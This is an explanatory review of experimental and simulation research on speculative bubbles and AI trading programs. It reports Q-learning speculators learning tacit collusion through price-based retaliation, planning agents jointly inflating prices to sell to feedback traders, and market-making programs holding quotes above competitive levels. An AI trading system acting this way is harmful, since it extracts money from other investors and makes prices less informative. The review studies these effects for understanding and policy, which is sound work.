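The three mistaken buyers are enough to change what a capable trader should do. When the limit is 1 and three in 29 people buy at 100, a trader who buys at 10 receives €1.03 on average, slightly more than the €1 for refusing. A trader who sees a price of 1 gains on average by buying if more than one person in ten buys at 10. Without a limit, a trader who sees a price of 100 or more gains on average by buying if at least 24% of the next traders would buy. In the experiment, about half of the students bought at these prices.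 Like a player who picks 0 in the guessing game, a trader who reasons all the way to the end and always refuses earns less than one who predicts the others correctly.

A trader can know that an asset is worthless, predict the other traders perfectly and still help create a bubble. Whoever buys last takes the loss. If the price is capped, the last buyer may be someone who made an obvious mistake, but without a cap it may be a sensible trader who was unlucky.

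Experience reduces bubbles when the reasoning takes only a few steps. In *Learning in Speculative Bubbles*, Hong, Moinas and Pouget (2018) had 132 students play the game 10 or 20 times with different partners. With a limit of 1 and ten rounds, the share of markets without a bubble rose from 30% in the first round to 80% in the last. With a limit of 10,000, bubbles did not fade, and buying seemed to become more common at prices of 10, 100 and 1,000.

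Hong and colleagues explain this with a learning model in which people repeat what has paid off. Their theory implies that traders often learn at first that speculation is profitable, but that bubbles disappear in the long run. Their estimates suggest that the students learned mainly from the results of their own choices, not from imagining what other choices would have earned. Q-learning programs learn in the same way, so they might also need many crashes before they stopped buying. A 2013 study by De Martino and others, cited by Hong and colleagues, found that people who are better at reading others' intentions are more likely to speculate in bubbles.

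### Mistakes, averages and levels

A model called quantal response explains the bubble game better than the cognitive hierarchy does. In this model, people make mistakes, make expensive ones less often, and know that others make mistakes too.

With a limit of 1, the cognitive hierarchy and quantal response models predict quite different patterns. If people think 1.5 steps ahead on average, as Camerer and colleagues found in other games, the cognitive hierarchy model predicts that 11% buy at a price of 100 and 89% buy at each of the lower prices, 10 and 1. If we set the error rate in a simple quantal response model so that 10% buy at 100, it predicts that about 52% buy at 10 and nearly everyone buys at 1. The students' behaviour was closer to the quantal response pattern, since those who knew they weren't last bought more often when they were three or more steps from the highest price than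 when they were one or two steps away. The version that fitted best also allowed traders to be unsure how error-prone the others were.

Another model, which fitted about equally well, assumes that people group similar situations together and know only how others behave on average within each group. In the bubble game, traders might expect one average behavior from everyone who knows they aren't last and another from everyone else. Moinas and Pouget note that Bianchi and Jehiel, in *Bubbles and Crashes with Partially Sophisticated Investors*, use this idea to show how bubbles can arise in a market where they would be impossible if everybody were known to be fully rational.

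For example, suppose that in every boom the price rises 8% a month for nine months and halves in the tenth. An investor who knows only that a crash comes in one month out of ten expects an average gain of about 2% a month and never sells. This investor is right about the average but suffers the whole crash. A trader who knows that the crash comes in the tenth month holds the asset for nine months and then sells. Software that reads the history of past booms in detail would be good at finding this kind of error, and it would profit by holding the asset alongside such investors for most of the boom.

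### How far to trust level-k models

Level-k reasoning predicts auction bids badly. *Going... going... wrong* (Rasooly, 2021) tested it in two kinds of auction, including one in which every bidder pays their bid but only the highest bidder wins the item. Suppose two bidders each value the item at a whole number from 0 to 15. A level-1 bidder expects the other to bid at random, so raising a bid by 1 appears to raise the chance of winning by 1/16. That is worth less than 1 even to someone who values the item at 15, so a level-1 bidder bids 0. A level-2 bidder then bids at most 1, and a level-3 bidder at most 2. In equilibrium, someone who values the item at 15 bids about 7.5.

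Actual bids were far higher than level-k predicts, and equilibrium predicted them better. Rasooly could make level-k fit only by assuming that people reasoned 30 to 35 levels deep. These levels were almost unrelated to the levels the same people showed in a simple game known to encourage such reasoning. When Rasooly asked participants to explain their bids, hardly any described thinking about what the others thought.

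Shapiro and colleagues found more mixed results. Their players earned money by choosing a number close to both an unknown true value and the other players' average. In groups where each player had both a private and a public signal of the true value, even players who began by following level-k often stopped. But collectively, the players in these groups relied less on the public signal than equilibrium predicts, and level-k models imply an error in the same direction.

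Suppose the public and private signals are equally accurate and matching the others accounts for 80% of the earnings. Under their formulas, a level-1 player puts a weight of 70% on the public signal, a level-2 player 78% and an equilibrium player 83%. The equilibrium player favors the public signal because everyone else can see it too. Deeper reasoning therefore ties the average choice more closely to errors in the public signal and less to what people know privately. If a market rewards traders for moving together, more sophisticated traders could make its prices less informative.

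Haltiwanger and Waldman's distinction holds despite the criticism of level-k, because the distinction requires only that some people make mistakes and that others can predict them. The results of the bubble game don't depend on levels either, since quantal response explains them better. Estimates that depend on how many traders are at each level are much less reliable. These include calculations of how much AI programs would earn in Dou and colleagues' market, where people have private signals. Shapiro and colleagues found that level-k worked worst under that condition.

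## Whether capable AI traders compete or coordinate

Even when trading against other people's mistakes is profitable, prices get close to fundamental value only if capable traders compete. Each of them would earn more if they all traded less aggressively.

Suppose an asset is worth 60 on average, and two speculators learn that today it is worth 72. The price starts at 60 and rises by 0.10 for each unit they buy. If they compete, each buys 40 units, the price rises to 68, and each earns 4 per unit, or 160 in total. Neither can earn more by buying a different amount while the other buys 40. If they form a cartel, each buys 30, the price rises only to 66, and each earns 180. But the cartel is hard to sustain, because a speculator who buys 45 while the other buys 30 earns about 203 and leaves the other with 135.

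The table extends the example to more speculators.

| Speculators | Mispricing if they compete | Mispricing in a cartel | Profit each if they compete | Profit each in a cartel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 160 | 180 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 6.0 | 58 | 90 |
| 9 | 1.2 | 6.0 | 14 | 40 |

A cartel of two speculators adds fairly little mispricing, because two competing speculators already leave a lot of it. With nine speculators, a cartel would leave five times as much mispricing as competition does, and each member would earn almost three times as much as it would by competing.

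Experiments suggest that people usually have to communicate to keep a cartel going, but programs may not need to. Aldridge describes a 2020 study by Emilio Calvano and colleagues in which Q-learning programs that set the prices of goods learned to charge more than the competitive price and to punish any program that cut its price.

### A market with two informed programs

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou and colleagues looked for similar behaviour among traders. In each period of their simulation, a new short-lived asset trades, much like an option about to expire. Two AI speculators know exactly what it will pay. Noise traders place random orders. "Information-insensitive" investors, such as pension funds or people who trade on chart patterns, buy when the price is below the asset's long-run average value and sell when it is above, regardless of the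 day's news. A market maker sees the combined orders of the speculators and noise traders and sets the price, using past data to estimate how such orders relate to value.

The speculators use Q-learning. Each keeps 46,500 scores, one for every combination of order size (15 options), current value, previous value and previous price. They choose at random at first and experiment less over time. A run ends when neither speculator has changed its strategy for a million periods, and Dou and colleagues ran each experiment 1,000 times.

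In a market with many information-insensitive investors and very little noise trading, the programs earned about 10% more than competing speculators would. That gain was about 75% of the extra profit that a cartel could make. In the example above, it corresponds to each speculator buying 35 units instead of 40. The price then reaches 67, so the mispricing is 5 instead of 4, and each speculator earns 175.

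Dou and colleagues find that collusion also makes prices less informative. Their measure compares how much the speculators' orders vary with how much the noise traders' orders vary, and it falls by 23% when speculators buy 35 units instead of 40. In these runs, the loss hardly matters to an observer who knows the speculators' rule. Noise traders' orders are typically about 0.1, while each speculator's are often above 100, so the observer could work out the value from the price almost exactly. The loss matters more when noise trading is heavy.

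Most of the speculators' profits come from the information-insensitive investors. With little noise, each speculator earned about 54 per period and these investors lost about 108 in total, while the noise traders and the market maker roughly broke even. The investors lose mainly because they trade against speculators who know the asset's value, so competition would not have helped them much. Two competing speculators would still have earned about 98 in total.

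With 1,000 times as much noise, the speculators still earned about 54 each, but about 20 of their combined 108 now came from noise traders. When Dou and colleagues multiplied the noise by another 2.5, the noise traders lost about 125 and the information-insensitive investors gained about 16.

### Retaliation when there is little noise

When there is little noise, the programs learn to retaliate. In the early, random phase, large orders tend to earn more than small ones, so both programs keep placing large orders once they stop experimenting. This keeps their profits low, so the scores of large orders slowly fall. The scores of small orders barely change, because the programs rarely place them.

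Eventually, small orders score higher than large ones after the price has moved only modestly. Both programs then switch to small orders and earn more, which raises the scores of small orders further. Large orders still score best after a large price move. The programs therefore trade cautiously after modest price moves, which are a sign that everyone else traded cautiously too, and aggressively after large ones.

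This makes cheating unprofitable. In the example, a speculator who buys 45 units gains about 23 once but loses 20 in each later period when both return to competing, so two such periods wipe out the gain. The programs have only learned which order earns the most after each price, without reasoning through this calculation.

To test this explanation, Dou and colleagues disturbed the price with an unexpected noise order. When this order was about 0.25% of a speculator's usual order, the programs did not react. When it was 2.5%, 11.5% or 15%, they traded aggressively in the next period, to roughly the same degree for all three sizes, and slightly aggressively in the one after. When the experimenters forced one program to place a larger order, it earned more in that period, and then both programs traded aggressively and earned less. When the programs could no longer see the previous price, the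 extra profit disappeared.

### Bad luck when there is a lot of noise

When noise trading is heavy, the programs can't retaliate against one another, because a large price move could easily have come from the noise traders. They still earn more than they would under competition, because they learn from unlucky losses to avoid large orders.

Suppose one speculator buys 30 units in the example. The other earns 200 on average by buying 40, and 180 by buying 30. Now suppose noise traders also push the price up or down by 5, with equal chances. Buying 40 then earns either 400 or nothing, and buying 30 earns either 330 or 30. If α, the weight a program gives to its latest result, is 0.1, two unlucky trades in a row lower the score of buying 40 from 200 to 162. The program then stops placing that order, so the score stays too low. A lucky streak does less lasting damage, because the program keeps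 placing the order and the order's score falls back towards the true average.

In these runs, when Dou and colleagues forced one program to trade aggressively, it earned more at the other's expense. The other program didn't respond, and the first returned to its earlier strategy in the next period. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity", as opposed to the "artificial intelligence" of retaliation. Giving more weight to future profits strengthens collusion that depends on retaliation, but makes almost no difference to collusion that comes from bad luck.

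Collusion is weakest at intermediate levels of noise. The price is then too noisy to reveal who has traded aggressively, but bad luck is not yet severe enough to deter the programs from placing large orders. In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, Goldstein describes this middle range as free of collusion, although average profits in the simulations stay above the competitive level at every level of noise.

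When there are few information-insensitive investors, the market maker focuses on inferring the asset's value from the orders it receives. The speculators then have to trade cautiously to hide what they know, so noise mostly determines the price and only the bad-luck kind of collusion appears.

### Would better programs compete?

A program that adjusted its scores more slowly would react less to bad luck. With an α of 0.01 instead of 0.1, it would take 11 unlucky trades in a row to push the score of buying 40 units below 180. In the simulations with heavy noise, collusive profits were much smaller when α was close to zero.

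A program could also learn from trades it didn't make. After each period, a speculator who knows how orders move the price can calculate what a different order would have earned. In the noisy example, doing this for both orders would soon show that buying 40 is better on average. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) proves a related result for auctions. The link between the algorithms' choices that sustains collusion disappears when the market's designer gives the algorithms enough feedback. This is a serious criticism of collusion through bad luck, since trading firms routinely estimate how their orders affect prices.

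It is weaker against retaliation. Dou and colleagues found that giving the programs more information, such as longer price histories, strengthened this kind of collusion. *Memory-Induced Supra-Competitive Outcomes Between Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Optimal Trade Execution* (2026) links profits above the competitive level to memory in programs that use neural networks instead of tables of scores. These programs split a large order into smaller ones to limit its effect on the price.

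Dou and colleagues also argue that firms might not want better programs. When there is a lot of noise, a speculator with a more careful program profits at the expense of one with a careless program, but both earn less if both are careful than if both are careless. In a further experiment, programs that could choose their own α settled on high values. Real firms may find it harder to keep using careless programs, because the first firm to upgrade earns more until its rivals catch up, and it may not expect them to catch up quickly.

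### Pushing prices up together

In the simulations so far, collusion makes the price move too little when there is news, but speculators that plan ahead can make it move too much. In *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, Dou (2026) describes joint work with Goldstein and Ji on a market where speculators trade alongside feedback traders and arbitrageurs with limited capital. The speculators use reinforcement learning with a planning module, which lets them anticipate how a trade today will affect their later opportunities.

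In the simulations that Goldstein presented, programs acting as speculators create a bubble together after good news and sell to the feedback traders who follow the rise. They can also do the reverse, pushing the price too low and buying back. They learn to do this without communicating.

Dou identifies two obstacles that make such a scheme harder to sustain than holding back. First, speculators are tempted to abandon the plan once the price has risen. If two of them have pushed a share worth 60 up to 80, each would like to sell first and leave the other to sell at a lower price. Second, punishment is weak, because if one speculator doesn't buy at the beginning, no large bubble forms and its partners have little to take away from it. The programs overcome both obstacles with a more complex version of the price-based retaliation described above.

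This behaviour arises when feedback trading is strong. Limits on the arbitrageurs presumably matter too, because with plenty of money they could sell as soon as the price passed 60. The feedback traders buy near the top and lose money.

Bubbles of this kind would not prove that speculators were coordinating, because competing speculators also push the price too high in the feedback-trading model of De Long and colleagues. An investigator who saw only the prices would struggle to tell competition from coordination.

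### Programs that post prices

Capable liquidity providers, like informed speculators, might fail to compete. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets*, Colliard, Foucault and Lovo (2025) studied Q-learning programs that act as liquidity providers. A client wants to buy one share, and two programs each quote a price without knowing what the share will pay. The client takes the lower quote if it is below what the share is worth to them. Each simulation repeats this with a million clients.

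If the programs competed perfectly, their quotes would be just high enough to cover their losses to clients who buy because the share is worth more. The programs learned to charge more when they faced a greater risk of such losses, but they also charged more than the competitive price. Their quotes were sometimes almost twice that price, according to HEC Paris' *AI Trading Algorithms Can Make Markets Less Competitive* (2026), a summary of the study by the same researchers.

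Retaliation can't explain this, because Colliard and colleagues designed the market to rule it out. The programs stop learning too soon. The gain from undercutting shrinks as their quotes fall. Suppose both quote 62 for a share worth 60 on average, and each serves half of the clients. Averaged over all clients, each earns 1 per client. Quoting 61.99 would win every client and earn 1.99, a gain of 0.99. Once both quote 60.20, undercutting by a cent raises the average profit from 0.10 to only 0.19, a gain of 0.09.

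If the share's payoff typically varies by 10, a program needs about 100 trials to reduce the effect of luck on its average profit to 0.99, but about 12,000 to reduce it to 0.09. Competition therefore lowers the quotes quickly at first, then stalls because the programs experiment less over time. The researchers estimate that programs might need billions of trades to become more competitive.

Their other results follow from the same problem:

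- Quotes move closer to the competitive price when there are more programs, because undercutting then wins more business. Standard theory predicts that two competitors would be enough.
- Allowing smaller price steps can make spreads wider, because the programs have more prices to test and test each one less often.
- The programs raise their quotes soon after their costs rise, but don't lower them when costs fall. Higher profits only confirm that the current quote works well.

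Even investors who trade rarely bear these costs, because anyone who accepts a quote pays too much. Colliard and colleagues find that the firms have little reason to make their programs experiment more, since doing so would eventually lead a rival's program to learn to cut prices as well.

Other designs produce competition. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making: Competition without Collusion*, Wang, Ventre and Polukarov (2025) trained one market maker alongside rivals with different goals, including one that tries to reduce its opponent's profit and one that can switch between this goal and pursuing its own profit. The choice of reward therefore matters, but a real firm has little reason to reward its program for hurting rivals if this doesn't raise its own profit.

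### When both sides gain from a higher price

*The Invisible Handshake* (Foscari, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2025) shows how trading programs might push a price up without retaliating against each other or making a mistake. In its model, one liquidity provider decides how strongly trades move the price, and one liquidity taker decides how much to trade. Both hold cash and shares, and both try to increase the value of their holdings at the current market price.

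Suppose the taker and the provider each hold 100 shares and the price is 60. The taker buys 10 shares from the provider, which pushes the price to 61. The taker pays 61 for each share, so neither gains from the trade itself, but each is 100 richer on paper because the 100 shares they already held are worth 1 more apiece. If the taker then sells the 10 shares back and the provider keeps the price at 61, they can start again, even though nothing about the company has changed.

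Foscari and colleagues prove that a common learning method, which repeatedly adjusts a strategy in whatever direction raises its reward, leads both sides to this behaviour in finite time. Both sides have the same incentive whether they care about their wealth after the next trade or in the distant future. The gap between price and fundamental value then grows without limit.

The model leaves out short sellers, who would normally stop this, because Foscari and colleagues argue that one trader's short position cancels out against another's when they look at each side of the market as a whole. But a short seller who expects the price to return to 60 would want to push it down. The model can't represent that conflict because it treats all takers as a single trader, which assumes that they act together. The two sides also can't turn their gains into cash, because the total amount of cash never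 changes. The model is best read as a warning about rewarding programs for the market value of their holdings, especially in small markets where their own trades set the price.

### How far the simulations apply to real markets

Some critics reject the word "collusion". Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, points out that Dou and colleagues use forms of the word 322 times, yet say that their programs have no agreement, communication or intent. Dou and colleagues define collusion by behaviour, as traders earning more than competition would allow while each could earn even more in the short run at the others' expense. The disagreement matters in law, but it doesn't change the prices investors pay.

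Training time is a bigger practical problem. The programs of Dou and colleagues needed between 20 million and about 50 billion periods to settle down. With six and a half hours of trading a day, that would take between three years and more than 8,000 years at one trade per second, or between about six hours and eight and a half years at one trade per millisecond. Real markets would change over the longer of these times, whereas the simulated market never does. Firms could train their programs in simulations instead, but the programs would then learn to deal with simulated rivals, and real rivals may not retaliate in the same way.

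Dou and colleagues' main experiments are also limited to two speculators, with no new entrants. When they raised the number from two to nine in the low-noise market, mispricing fell, and the speculators captured a smaller share of the possible cartel profit once there were four or more. With heavy noise, mispricing also fell, but the speculators' share of that profit grew with their number, contrary to the paper's theory. High profits should attract new firms, and a newcomer with a different program might not follow the rules the others had learned. However, the simulated speculators still colluded when they learned at different speeds.

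Programs can also fail in the opposite way, as the five AI traders that lost money in Gufler and colleagues' simulation did. Unlike the speculators in Dou and colleagues' study, these traders had no private information. Real programs might resemble them more than the speculators, partly because real programs would have far less time to learn than the speculators did.

Learning programs can collude in markets other than shares. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, simulated power companies whose programs bid repeatedly to sell electricity, and in some cases the programs learned to keep their profits above the competitive level. Electricity markets, like some markets for thinly traded securities, have few sellers, who meet again and again. Collusion is less likely in the market for a large company's shares.

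Language models may coordinate less than Q-learners, as they did in Kazinnik's study of mutual-fund withdrawals. That would make them less likely to fall into collusion through bad luck. But they can reason about rivals, so they might deliberately adopt retaliation without needing millions of trials.

Goldstein argues that experiments on programs carry over to real markets better than experiments on people, because a program is not aware of being in a laboratory. A program's behaviour still depends on its rivals, the amount of noise and how long conditions stay the same. Nobody can yet check how closely the simulations match real markets in these respects because, as Goldstein acknowledges, no data are available on which traders use which algorithms.

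## Laboratory markets where people trade alongside programs

In a laboratory market, the experimenters know which traders are programs, what rules the programs follow and what the asset is worth. They can also run the same market with and without a program and compare prices and people's earnings.

### A share that loses value every period

Many of these experiments build on a market that Vernon Smith, Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams designed in 1988. Nine people start with some cash and some shares, and trade for 15 periods. After each period, every share pays a dividend of 0, 8, 28 or 60, all equally likely, so the average is 24. After the last dividend, the shares are worthless. A share's fundamental value is therefore 15 × 24, or 360, at the start and falls by 24 each period. Everyone knows these rules, and nobody may borrow money or sell short.

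If all nine people were rational and cared only about their average earnings, they would have no reason to trade. In practice they trade a lot and usually produce a bubble. The price starts below fundamental value, climbs well above it while the value is falling, and collapses near the end. Farjam and Kirchkamp (2015) note in *Bubbles in hybrid markets* that the price often exceeds the most a share could pay. In period 10, for example, six dividends remain, so a share is worth 144 and can't pay more than 360. Someone who buys it for 400 will lose money unless someone else later pays enough for it.

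The bubble survives short selling, futures markets and the use of professional traders, according to *Humans in charge of trading robots* (Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues, 2024). It usually shrinks when the same people play again, but Kopányi-Peuker and Weber found in *Experience Does not Eliminate Bubbles* (2018) that bubbles can persist among experienced participants. *Trading Institutions in Experimental Asset Markets Theory and Evidence* (2024) reports smaller bubbles when all the trades in a period take place at one price.

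### When everyone in the market is capable

Bosch-Rosa, Meissner and Bosch-Domènech (2017), in *Cognitive bubbles*, gave people a set of tests of cognitive skill, then invited the high and low scorers to separate markets of the 1988 type. The usual bubble and crash appeared only in the low scorers' markets.

This fits Fama's view that sophisticated traders keep prices near value, but only for markets where every trader is sophisticated. In the forecasting example with complements, one naive forecaster among five accurate ones kept the price almost 31 above value. Diversity in cognitive ability enlarges mispricing, according to the title of a 2015 paper by Nobuyuki Hanaki and others that Bosch-Rosa and colleagues cite.

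In an early version of the paper, Bosch-Rosa and colleagues blamed these bubbles on confused participants and doubted that they tell us much about real markets. But people may understand the share well and expect others to overpay for it. *Algorithmic trading in experimental markets with human traders* (Bao, Nekrasova and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2017 study in which Akiyama and others tested this. Some participants traded with five other people. Others traded with five programs that they knew would always trade at fundamental value, so any mistakes they made had to come from confusion. The comparison suggests that uncertainty about other traders causes part of the mispricing, so a capable trader might have good reason to join in a bubble.

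### Twin shares and arbitrage programs

*Arbitrage bots in experimental asset markets* (Angerer, Neugebauer and Shachat, 2023) studies what happens when a program joins a market of people. In each market, nine participants (eight in some groups) traded two shares, A and B, for ten periods. A paid the same random dividend as in the 1988 market, and B paid 24 more than A each period. At the start, expected total dividends were 240 for A and 480 for B. Nobody knew what either share would pay, but B was certain to pay 240 more than A in total, so its starting price should have been exactly 240 higher. Participants could borrow money and sell short, within limits.

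Each group traded either without a program or with one of three programs that made money when the two prices were out of line:

- The fast taker accepted people's offers as soon as they left a gap. For example, if one person offered to sell A for 200 and another offered to buy B for 470, it bought A and sold B, collecting 270. Over ten periods it would pay out 240 more in dividends than it received, so it gained 30 whatever the dividends were.
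- The slow taker did the same, but only after people had taken four more actions in the market, and only if the gap was still there.
- The provider posted offers of its own. If someone offered to buy A for 250, the matching price for B was 490, and the program might offer to buy B for 460. If anybody accepted, it immediately sold A to the first person for 250, and again gained 30.

The table shows how far B's price was from the price implied by A's price, how far each share's price was from its fundamental value, and what the program earned per market.

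| Program | Gap between the twins | Mispricing of A | Mispricing of B | Program's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 38% | 38% | – |
| Slow taker | 18% | 31% | 25% | 330 |
| Fast taker | 18% | 39% | 29% | 990 |
| Provider | 10% | 34% | 22% | 1,220 |

All three programs brought the two prices into line with each other, but only the provider reliably brought them closer to fundamental value, with strong evidence for B and weak evidence for A. B's average mispricing also fell with the takers, but the groups differed so much that the drop could easily be due to chance.

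The fast taker example shows why bringing two prices into line need not make either of them right. At 200, A is underpriced by 40, and at 470, B is underpriced by 10. The program's purchase pushes A up towards its value, but its sale pushes B further below its own. Neither the taker nor the provider uses an estimate of what either share is worth, and Angerer and colleagues did not expect the provider to reduce mispricing. They think it helped because its offers added to the buying when prices were below value and to the selling when they were above.

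Prices in this experiment were too low on average, whether or not a program was trading, so the results are better evidence about underpriced shares than about bubbles.

### How much the arbitrage programs took

Trading A and B only transfers money between traders, so everything the programs earned came from the people. Angerer and colleagues express these earnings as a percentage of one participant's starting cash and shares, which were worth 4,180. The provider earned 29%, the fast taker 24% and the slow taker 8%. Split among nine people, the losses average about 136, 110 and 37 each, or roughly 3%, 3% and 1% of their starting wealth. These losses are small compared with the normal differences between participants, whose earnings had a standard deviation of 57%.

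The fast taker earned three times as much as the slow one, mainly because it traded three times as often. Its speed did not improve prices, as the price gap between the twins was the same size in both cases. Profiting from speed in this way resembles sniping in real markets.

Angerer and colleagues expected the programs to hurt some people more than others, but found no sign of it. People who scored low on a short reasoning test, and people who traded a lot, did worse whether or not a program was present. In this experiment, being less skilled than the other people mattered more than having a program in the market. Each extra correct answer on the three-question test went with about 300 more in earnings per market, more than twice the amount by which the most harmful program reduced the average person's earnings.

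### Programs that react to news

In the experiments so far, one trader can gain only if another loses. Real trade can benefit both sides, for example when a retired person sells shares to someone saving for old age. Corgnet, DeSantis and Siemroth (2023), in *Algorithmic Trading, Price Efficiency and Welfare*, built such gains into a market to measure whether programs increase them.

Eight traders had 100 seconds to trade shares that would all pay either 20 or 80, with equal chances. Five of the traders received an extra 10 for each share they held at the end, so the eight traders' combined earnings rose by 10 whenever one of the other three sold a share to one of the five. The three could sell 20 shares in total, so the largest possible gain was 200. Between 40 and 60 seconds into trading, everyone learned from an announcement whether the shares would pay 20 or 80.

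One of the three sellers was a large trader with 12 shares. This trader was a person in a third of the groups, a liquidity-taking program in another third and a liquidity-providing program in the rest. The taker accepted any offer with a positive expected profit, and it checked every offer in the order book the moment the news came out. If a person had offered to buy at 50 and the news was bad, the taker sold them a share worth 20 before they could cancel. The provider always offered to buy a little below the share's value and to sell a little above it, and it improved its prices when people competed with it.

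Each of the 30 groups traded in 20 markets. In the table, a price is efficient if it lies between what the share is worth to the two types of trader, for example between 80 and 90 after good news. Earnings are averages per market for the seven people other than the large trader.

| | People only | With the taker | With the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of possible gains realised | 35% | 43% | 60% |
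| Trades at efficient prices | 51% | 65% | 75% |
| Earnings, higher cognitive skill | 657 | 628 | 647 |
| Earnings, lower cognitive skill | 604 | 609 | 623 |

The provider clearly increased the gains from trade, by about 52 per market. Corgnet and colleagues attribute most of this to more accurate prices, which helped shares reach the people who valued them most. But the provider kept almost all of the increase, and the seven people together gained only 2, which is indistinguishable from zero.

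With the taker, total gains rose from 35% to 43%, a difference small enough to be chance. Prices became more efficient, but the seven people together lost 86 per market, more than the 70 or so that all the traders in a people-only market gained by trading. Corgnet and colleagues put the loss at 2% of the people's earnings, which looks small because most of those earnings are the cash and shares they started with.

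Almost all of this loss came from offers that people had not cancelled when the news arrived. People gradually learned to avoid leaving such offers open, so the taker found fewer of them in later markets.

The taker was worse for people than the provider, but its trading profit was 49% higher. A firm choosing between them would therefore pick the taker unless fees or rules changed the comparison.

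Corgnet and colleagues' provider cost people nothing, while the one in the twin-share market took more from them than either taker did. One reason is that the twin shares were worth the same to everybody, so there were no gains from trade to cover the program's profit. The provider in the news experiment also aimed to make at most 5 on a share, while the one in the twin-share market aimed for a random margin of up to 120 at the start and had no rival program to push it down.

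### Why the earnings gap narrowed

Corgnet and colleagues classed people as having higher cognitive skill if they solved at least one of four reasoning puzzles. This group earned 9% more than the others in people-only markets, but only about 3% more with a program in the market.

The taker narrowed the gap mainly by hurting the more skilled people, who earned 29 less than in the people-only markets, while the less skilled earned about 6 more. With the provider, the less skilled gained about 20 and the more skilled lost about 10. In a combined analysis, the less skilled earned more and the more skilled earned less when a program was present, but the gain to the less skilled is not statistically significant when each program is tested separately.

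Without a program, the less skilled people made about six trades per market, and 42% of these were mistakes, meaning trades on which they could expect to lose money. When a program was present, they made between four and five trades, so they had fewer chances to lose money, although the proportion of mistakes stayed about the same. The more skilled people traded as often as before, but with the taker their proportion of mistakes rose from 23% to 36%. An ordinary investor may therefore be able to limit the damage from a faster opponent by trading less.

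People who said they disliked robots did not trade less when they faced a program. They made more mistakes and earned less.

### When people only expect a program

A program might also change a market by changing what people expect of each other. Farjam and Kirchkamp tested this by comparing markets in which no program traded. They asked 12 people who had just traded in a market of the 1988 type how a computer would trade in it, and made a picture of the most common words in their answers. They showed this picture to all later participants and said it described the program.

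The participants then traded in groups of six. The experimenters compared two sets of groups. They told one set that all the traders were human and the other that a program might be present, although none was. To keep this statement honest, they ran a third set of groups that did include a program. There were 12 groups in each condition, and all the participants were men.

Bubbles were clearly smaller in the groups that thought a program might be there, by somewhere between 15% and 44% of the average mispricing. Trading speed and price volatility did not change noticeably. The idea of a program reduced bubbles even though only 13 of the 72 people who might have been facing one thought afterwards that they had been.

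Farjam and Kirchkamp suggest two explanations. People may get less excited when they think they are playing against a computer, and other experiments have linked excitement to larger bubbles. People may also expect programs to be more rational than humans, and so less likely to buy an overpriced share from them later.

Other studies have not reliably found this effect. Angerer and colleagues told half of their people-only groups that a program might take part. Average mispricing was about 32% in these groups and 43% in the others, but the difference was not statistically significant with only eight groups of each kind. Bao and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment by Sandrine Jacob Leal and Hanaki in which similar announcements changed people's first forecasts but had little effect on prices.

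The results may disagree because the experimenters told participants different things about the program. Farjam and Kirchkamp gave participants an idea of how it would trade, while Angerer and colleagues told theirs nothing about its strategy. If the effect depends on people believing that programs trade sensibly, it could disappear once they see programs chase a bubble.

Keeping a trading program secret may make prices less accurate. Bao and colleagues describe a 2006 study by Jens Grossklags and Carsten Schmidt in which an arbitrage program had this effect when people did not know about it. People who knew about the program made offers closer to fundamental value, and prices improved.

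### Programs in people's own hands

Asparouhova and colleagues let the participants use programs themselves. In 13 sessions, groups of eight or nine students traded a share of the 1988 type and could launch simple programs at any time while still trading by hand. They chose whether a program posted or accepted offers, whether it bought, sold or did both, and at what price. In four other sessions, students could only trade by hand.

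Asparouhova and colleagues expected trading programs to shrink bubbles, because people have to think ahead when they choose a program's price. They also thought people would choose more carefully if they couldn't change their minds, so in some sessions nobody could stop a program once it was running. In others, people also paid a penalty if they did not launch one in time.

The programs did not make bubbles smaller or rarer. The average price was $1.79 away from fundamental value when people traded by hand. In the three kinds of session with programs it was $1.72, $2.09 and $1.61 away, none of which differs significantly from $1.79. People used the programs heavily, and between two-thirds and four-fifths of trades involved one.

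This result is less surprising given the design, since the programs bought at whatever price their owners chose. If a share is worth $5 but a program's owner expects its price to reach $9, the program will still pay $7 for it. The software let people trade faster and more patiently, but it didn't help them judge what the share was worth or predict what others would do.

Early trading also became less orderly. The gap between the best offers to buy and to sell was wider than in the manual sessions for the first ten periods, and the price jumped and crashed more often. In the first period of one session, people launched 35 programs but stopped most of them almost immediately, because they were still finding out what others were doing. However, after allowing for the period in which each jump happened, only the sessions with a penalty had significantly more jumps. Crashes were less likely in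 trades that involved an order placed by hand.

People who used programs did not earn more on average, but those who also traded by hand did. About 40% of the programs they launched were liquidity takers. Asparouhova and colleagues cite a study of a real market in which takers began only about one in five trades involving programs. They think the true share of takers in real markets may be higher, because a taker that is waiting for a good offer does not appear in the data.

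They also used their data to evaluate the variance ratio, a common test of real prices that checks whether price changes over long periods vary as much as short-period changes would predict. The test gave the wrong answer about mispricing in the laboratory market, where the correct answer was known. Studies that rely on it to show that programs have made real prices more accurate therefore deserve some caution.

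### Programs do not always beat people

Bao and colleagues also review experiments that compare the earnings of programs and people. Many use a simpler market in which each buyer has a private value for the good and each seller a private cost. In a 2001 study by Rajarshi Das and others, six people traded with six programs in such a market and earned about 20% less than the programs. But in a 2020 study by Peng and others, people beat a fast program of a similar type in most of the market structures tested. In an experiment by Todd Feldman and Daniel Friedman, people usually earned less than the programs but sometimes did better during crashes.

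Good prices are also poor evidence that the traders are clever. In 1993, Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder had programs make random offers in the simpler market, barring them only from trading at a loss. The programs realised 99% of the possible gains, about as much as people do. John Duffy and Utku Ünver later used programs that were almost as simple in the 1988 market, and reproduced its bubbles and crashes. In both cases, the rules of the market produced much of the result.

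### What fixed programs cannot do

The programs in these experiments followed a few simple, fixed rules. Corgnet and colleagues call the design of their taker "intentionally simple". Asparouhova and colleagues distinguish programs like theirs from ones that adapt their strategy through reinforcement learning. None of the programs had to work out a share's value from difficult data, because the experimenters supplied the value in the news experiment, and the program in the twin-share market needed only the difference between two values.

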